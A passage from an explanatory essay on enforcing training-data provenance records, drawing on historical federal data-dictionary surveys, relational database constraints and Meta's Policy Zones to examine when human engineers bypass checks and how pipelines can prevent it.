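A signature is worth less if the signer only approves a draft. Arda and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested whether their approved answers favoured the model that had drafted them. Their volunteers had started from drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the team had ten papers checked again, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. Against the first set of approved answers for these papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.824 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.673. Against the second set, they scored 0.634 and 0.930. At least three people had rated every answer both times. Reviewers apparently tend to accept a plausible draft, so for consent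 and purpose it would be safer for the signer to write an answer before seeing one from a model.

The developer can also require evidence with the signature. For example, Gebru and colleagues ask for the exact wording that people agreed to. The job can require a copy of the consent form and store its hash, so that nobody can swap in a better form later unnoticed. An auditor who doubts the answer can then read the form and contact a few of the people who supposedly agreed to it.

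## Whether enforcement holds in practice

A training job can require a signature, an expiry date and a matching hash, but an engineer can bypass all three by training on an unchecked copy of the files. The engineer may not mean to mislead anyone. Suppose a run stops on a Friday evening because the signatures for three of 200 sources have expired, and the people who could renew them have gone home. The engineer can switch the job to last month's copy in a minute, but the manifest will then no longer describe the data used to train the model.

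There is little public evidence on how often AI developers do this. Database departments faced the same temptation from the 1970s on, and people at the time recorded what happened.

### What 13 federal agencies did with their dictionaries

Konig and Newton (1981), in *Federal Requirements for a Federal Information Processing Standard Data Dictionary System*, report 14 interviews with 37 people at federal agencies around Washington. Two interviews concerned the same dictionary, so the survey covers 13 agencies. Konig and Newton, who worked for the National Bureau of Standards, chose only agencies that had experience with data dictionaries, although six were still installing theirs or had used it only briefly.

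None of the dictionaries had total control over other systems. Four had some:

- Two agencies' dictionaries supplied data descriptions to programs through a shared library of source code.
- One agency's dictionary generated the schemas for its database, but staff edited them by hand before using them.
- One agency reached its database through the dictionary, but people could also reach it by other methods.

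Hand-editing a generated schema creates a second copy, which is the problem an active dictionary should remove. The next time the dictionary generates the schema, somebody has to remember the edits and make them again.

Only one agency used its dictionary to enforce standards. Routines in its database system called the dictionary to check whether compiled programs used the standard data elements, then printed any deviations. This falls in the checked grade because printing deviations doesn't stop a program from running. Another agency had tried to control its operations and scheduling from the dictionary, but it switched to other software after keeping the dictionary synchronised with the database system became a major problem.

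The agencies wanted more than this. On 12 of the 18 rating forms they returned, respondents rated a dictionary's ability to generate data descriptions for programs as indispensable or widely required. Its ability to generate database control data, such as schemas, also received one of these ratings on 12 forms. Looking up entries one by one and assembling the descriptions by hand received one on only five forms.

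Konig and Newton treated a feature as a strong candidate for the federal standard if it had at least 14 such ratings, so both kinds of generation were only possible candidates. Database control data raised a further difficulty because agencies used several kinds of database, and each needed different control data. The consensus was that the most important use of a dictionary was, and would remain, to inventory, describe and standardise data, all of which a passive dictionary can do.

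The survey covered only thirteen agencies, too few to show how common active dictionaries were elsewhere, and the answers were the interviewees' own judgments. But it shows that agencies could own dictionary software, want it to control their programs, and still leave ways to bypass it.

### Why people went around the dictionary

EDP Analyzer's *Installing a Data Dictionary* (1978), an issue of a newsletter for computing managers, recommends that once the dictionary holds enough standard definitions, every program and database should have to get its definitions from there, with "no direct inputs" allowed. It also describes a prediction by Henry Lefkovits, who had written a book on data dictionaries, that when somebody changed a definition, the system would block every program that used it until staff had made any necessary changes and released the program again. A training job that rejects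 unregistered files works on the same principle.

The newsletter's account of Marathon Oil shows why staff might dislike such a policy. In 1976 the company decided to install a dictionary for developing new systems. Once users had accepted a system, only data administrators could change its definitions. Programmers lost some control over definitions, and disagreements between analysts, programmers and administrators became open. Marathon's managers were pleased with the dictionary overall and blamed the friction on the new discipline, not the software. The dictionary had worked best for new systems that shared no data with old ones, and Marathon had not yet connected it to daily operations.

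AI developers seldom start from scratch, because a new corpus usually includes data from earlier ones. Macy's California, a department store chain, had a similar problem when it tested a data dictionary. Software could collect some definitions from existing programs, but they were incomplete and some had to be changed. A developer that adopts a manifest today can hash every old file in a day or two, but finding out where the files came from could take months.

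Keith Setzer, an executive at a company that sold data dictionaries, told EDP Analyzer about three situations in which they often failed. Departments might see the dictionary as an attempt to take control of their data. The organisation might have years of inconsistent definitions to clean up. Or it might cut the budget, and a dictionary is an easy target because it produces no invoices or orders. Setzer's account of these failures is more credible because he had an interest in selling dictionaries.

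Even data dictionary software could not always stop other programs from damaging the dictionary. Hewlett-Packard's *Dictionary/3000 Reference Manual* (1982) opens with a warning that using any utility program not on a short list can destroy the dictionary's integrity.

The National Bureau of Standards mostly offered organisational remedies in its 1980 guideline, which was also called FIPS 76. It advised agencies to:

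- set up a central support group with a budget and the authority to enforce standards
- include users on a steering committee, partly to reduce resistance
- name someone who could settle disputes over entries
- keep paying for data entry and training after installation
- start with an application that was likely to succeed and met a real need
- monitor error rates, and check whether people used the dictionary as intended

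If people did not use the tool as intended, the group was to look at training, ease of use and response time. This treats avoidance as a likely sign of a bad tool, which seems sensible. A developer whose engineers keep bypassing the manifest should probably find out how long it takes to correct an entry before blaming them.

### The federal standard

The federal standard required only a passive dictionary. The National Bureau of Standards also wanted the dictionary to be independent of any vendor's hardware or supporting software, so that agencies could move it between computers. According to Konig and Newton, vendors objected that a separate dictionary might be less efficient and that many of the benefits came from integrating it fully with other software, such as the database system.

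To control a compiler or a database, a data dictionary needs a connection built for that particular product, and each connection makes the dictionary harder to move. Croissant, a metadata format for datasets, involves a similar compromise. It fits almost any dataset, but programs can read the data without it.

*A Technical Overview of the Information Resource Dictionary System* (Goldfine and Konig, 1988) describes the result eight years later. The standard had a core and five optional modules, including one that let application programs send commands to the dictionary. A more basic interface, which would let compilers and database systems take their definitions directly from the dictionary, was still under development. It was meant to allow the dictionary to be "truly 'active'".

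The government adopted the standard as FIPS 156 in April 1989 and withdrew it on 29 July 1997, the same day as FIPS 76, according to NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* (2016). NIST (1997) withdrew 33 publications that day on the general ground that they were obsolete or did not reflect current industry standards, so the withdrawal was not a judgment on active dictionaries.

### What relational databases could enforce

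Active descriptions succeeded inside the database itself. A relational database keeps data in tables, and a single program, the engine, handles requests to read or change them. Edgar Codd, who pioneered the relational model, published a set of rules in 1985 for judging whether a product deserved the name. They include these requirements:

- The database describes itself in a catalogue, which authorised users can query in the same language as the data.
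- The catalogue, not the application programs, holds the constraints, which are rules that the data must obey.
- Nobody can use a lower-level language to get around those constraints.

Textbooks have differed on whether products meet all of Codd's rules, but the catalogue became a normal part of a database. If the catalogue specifies that a customer number is a letter followed by six digits and a program tries to add "4471", the engine looks up the column's constraint, compares the value with it and returns an error.

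The engine can enforce this description because it needs the table's structure to find any value, and because ordinary programs can write to the table only through the engine. It can also check a value's format using only the value itself. None of this applies to the note that customer numbers come from the sales department.

*Metadata Management for Large Statistical Databases* (McCarthy, 1982) describes an early form of this division. Most relational systems already treated metadata as data, but the metadata they held was "quite limited". Database software used physical details and security rules, while textual descriptions and footnotes were mainly for people. McCarthy's example was SEEDIS, a system at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory with 2.5 billion values of social, economic and environmental data. Its users had to maintain schemas, data dictionaries and documentation separately.

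McCarthy also shows that the same fact can be passive or active, depending on how it is recorded. A unit of measurement is part of what a number means, and it would be passive if a footnote stated it. But if the unit is a code from a fixed list, it is active for a program that uses it to convert miles to kilometres or to flag an error when somebody adds gallons to miles.

Many database engines let an administrator switch off constraints to load a large file faster, just as loaders for public datasets let users skip checks. Training data usually arrives in large files, so an AI developer would normally load it with constraints off.

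### Why training files are harder to control

A supplier might deliver documents to one storage system, where a data team cleans them and copies the result to another. A research team then takes a subset, and an engineer copies it to disks near the training chips. A program can open any of these copies without reading the manifest.

| | Relational database | Typical training files |
|---|---|---|
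| How programs read the data | Through the engine | Directly, if they have permission |
| What happens without the description | The engine can't find the values | The files open as usual |
| How common copies are | Exports happen, and lose the constraints | Nearly every stage makes one |
| Who controls the route | Usually one organisation | Suppliers, several teams and often a cloud company |

Small losses add up over a series of handovers. If 95% of the files kept their records at each of five handovers, and the losses were independent, about 77% (0.95⁵) would still have them at the end.

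One remedy is to put the description in the same file as the data. SEEDIS did this for much of its metadata, and its analysis programs read and produced these self-describing files. McCarthy explains that users then didn't have to re-enter labels at each step. For training data, each document could include its source, licence and approval, and the cleaning software could copy them into its output. But every other tool that processes the documents would have to copy them too, and a ten-line script that extracts only the text would drop them.

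A developer can also restrict access to a single route, as a database does, by encrypting the stored files and letting only the loading software obtain the key, once it has found each file in the manifest. Training would then need the manifest much as a database engine needs its catalogue. However, a job that has legitimately loaded the data could still write an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

### Meta's data-use rules

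Meta has published accounts of a system that also controls where data goes next. It addresses purpose limitation, which means using data only for the purposes disclosed when the company collected it. For example, a phone number someone gave for account security should not reach a system that chooses advertisements.

In 2022 the news site Vice reported on a leaked memo that Facebook privacy engineers wrote in 2021. The engineers said they lacked adequate control over how the company's systems used data, so they could not confidently promise to keep particular data out of a particular use. The company replied that the memo did not describe all its privacy controls.

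Meta (2024) explains that it had combined checks at individual points with data lineage. This worked at a small scale, but staff still had to audit many separate tables and other stores of data. The company therefore moved to information flow control, in a system it calls Policy Zones. In general, this method works as follows:

1. Somebody labels a source of data with the uses it permits.
2. When a program reads the source, the software works out which outputs will contain data from it.
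3. Each output has to carry a compatible label.
4. If an output doesn't, the software blocks the transfer.

Meta (2025) reports that Policy Zones enforces such labels while programs run, partly by analysing database queries. The company's data warehouse holds exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Meta says the system covers millions of data flows a day and checks user consent trillions of times an hour. These figures suggest that a very large operation can enforce labels and keep running, but they don't measure how much data moves outside the system or how many labels are wrong.

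*Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), from Meta's engineers, also lists several difficulties, including label creep, in which restrictions spread to data that doesn't need them. How far they spread depends heavily on how much data each label covers. Suppose 1,000 restricted documents are scattered at random among 1,000,000, stored in files of 1,000 documents each. The chance that a file contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Labelling whole files would therefore restrict about 63% of the corpus because of 0.1% of the documents. Labelling each document would avoid this but require a thousand times as many labels.

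Waye also mentions keeping labels consistent across systems and reclassifying data, which means changing its label. A team that has removed the names from a set of customer messages may reasonably want to lift a restriction on them, but if it missed some names, the mistake affects everything made from those messages. Reclassification is harder with AI training because, under a strict rule, a model trained on restricted messages would inherit their label, as would any text it wrote. The developer would need to decide where the restriction ends.

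Marsala's (2025) talk, *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones: What We Tried That Didn't Work*, reviewed early versions of the system and why some approaches were ineffective. A developer planning its first enforced manifest should probably expect to replace it at least once.

Policy Zones is still the most encouraging of these cases for training data, because the software can act on an asserted fact (the permitted use) every time the data moves. But Meta has the advantage of running both the warehouse and much of the software that processes the data. A developer that buys training data can't enforce labels inside a supplier's systems and has to trust whatever label arrives with the files.

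### When enforcement holds

The successes and failures point to six conditions.

| Condition | Where it was met | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The software needs the fact to do its work | A database engine needs the structure of its tables | Notes on meaning and origin |
| There is no easier route to the data | Ordinary programs go through the engine | One agency's database was open to other methods |
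| Nobody edits the description after software generates it | The engine reads its own catalogue | One agency edited its schemas by hand |
| The description can't fall out of step with the system it controls | The catalogue is part of the database | One agency's attempt to control scheduling |
| A mismatch stops the work | The engine rejects a badly formed value | One agency only printed deviations |
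| Someone has the authority and time to correct the record | Marathon's data administrators | Dictionary projects that lost their budget |

A training pipeline can meet most of these conditions for hashes and file lists if the developer blocks other ways to access the data. For licences and consent, the developer has to add a rule that makes the training job depend on the recorded entry, as Meta did for permitted uses.

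The second condition is the easiest to overlook, because bypassing a check triggers no alert. To look for bypasses, a developer can compare the list of all training runs, kept by the software that assigns chips to jobs, with the manifest system's list of the runs it approved. If the first list has 400 runs and the second has 388, somebody should be able to explain the other 12. An auditor could ask for the same comparison, and could also change one file in a test corpus to see whether the job rejects it. A developer could still falsify both lists, but these tests should catch most ordinary shortcuts.

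The check also needs a legitimate override, because it will block some jobs by mistake. An override could require a name, a reason and a list of the affected files, and the system could attach this record to the resulting model. Without an override, engineers who urgently need to run a job will probably find a way around the check that leaves no record.

### Delay and overhead

Most users in the 1981 survey were satisfied with their dictionary's response time and its demands on the computer. But two agencies complained that some queries took too long, including one that took an hour and cost $500. Another agency was testing dictionary software that it had moved to a smaller computer, where responses took seven to 20 times as long and a sort went from 30 minutes to eight hours.

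Checking hashes costs less than waiting for people to resolve a false alarm. A machine that reads and hashes one gigabyte a second would need about five and a half hours for a 20-terabyte corpus, and 40 such machines would need about eight minutes. If a false alarm leaves 1,000 chips idle for four hours, at $3 per chip per hour, it costs $12,000, and the team also loses half a working day. The person who maintains the manifest may never see that cost, while the engineer who is waiting has good reason to look for a way around the check.

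Strict checks can also keep out useful but unfinished work. Several agencies told Konig and Newton that rigid integrity checks might prevent staff from entering a description before they had all the details. As a compromise, Setzer's company let people make online updates to test definitions in its dictionary, but not to production definitions. An AI developer could similarly accept blank licence fields for small experiments and refuse them for any model it plans to release. If an experiment turns out well, however, the developer has to fill in the blanks before release, or remove the data and retrain.
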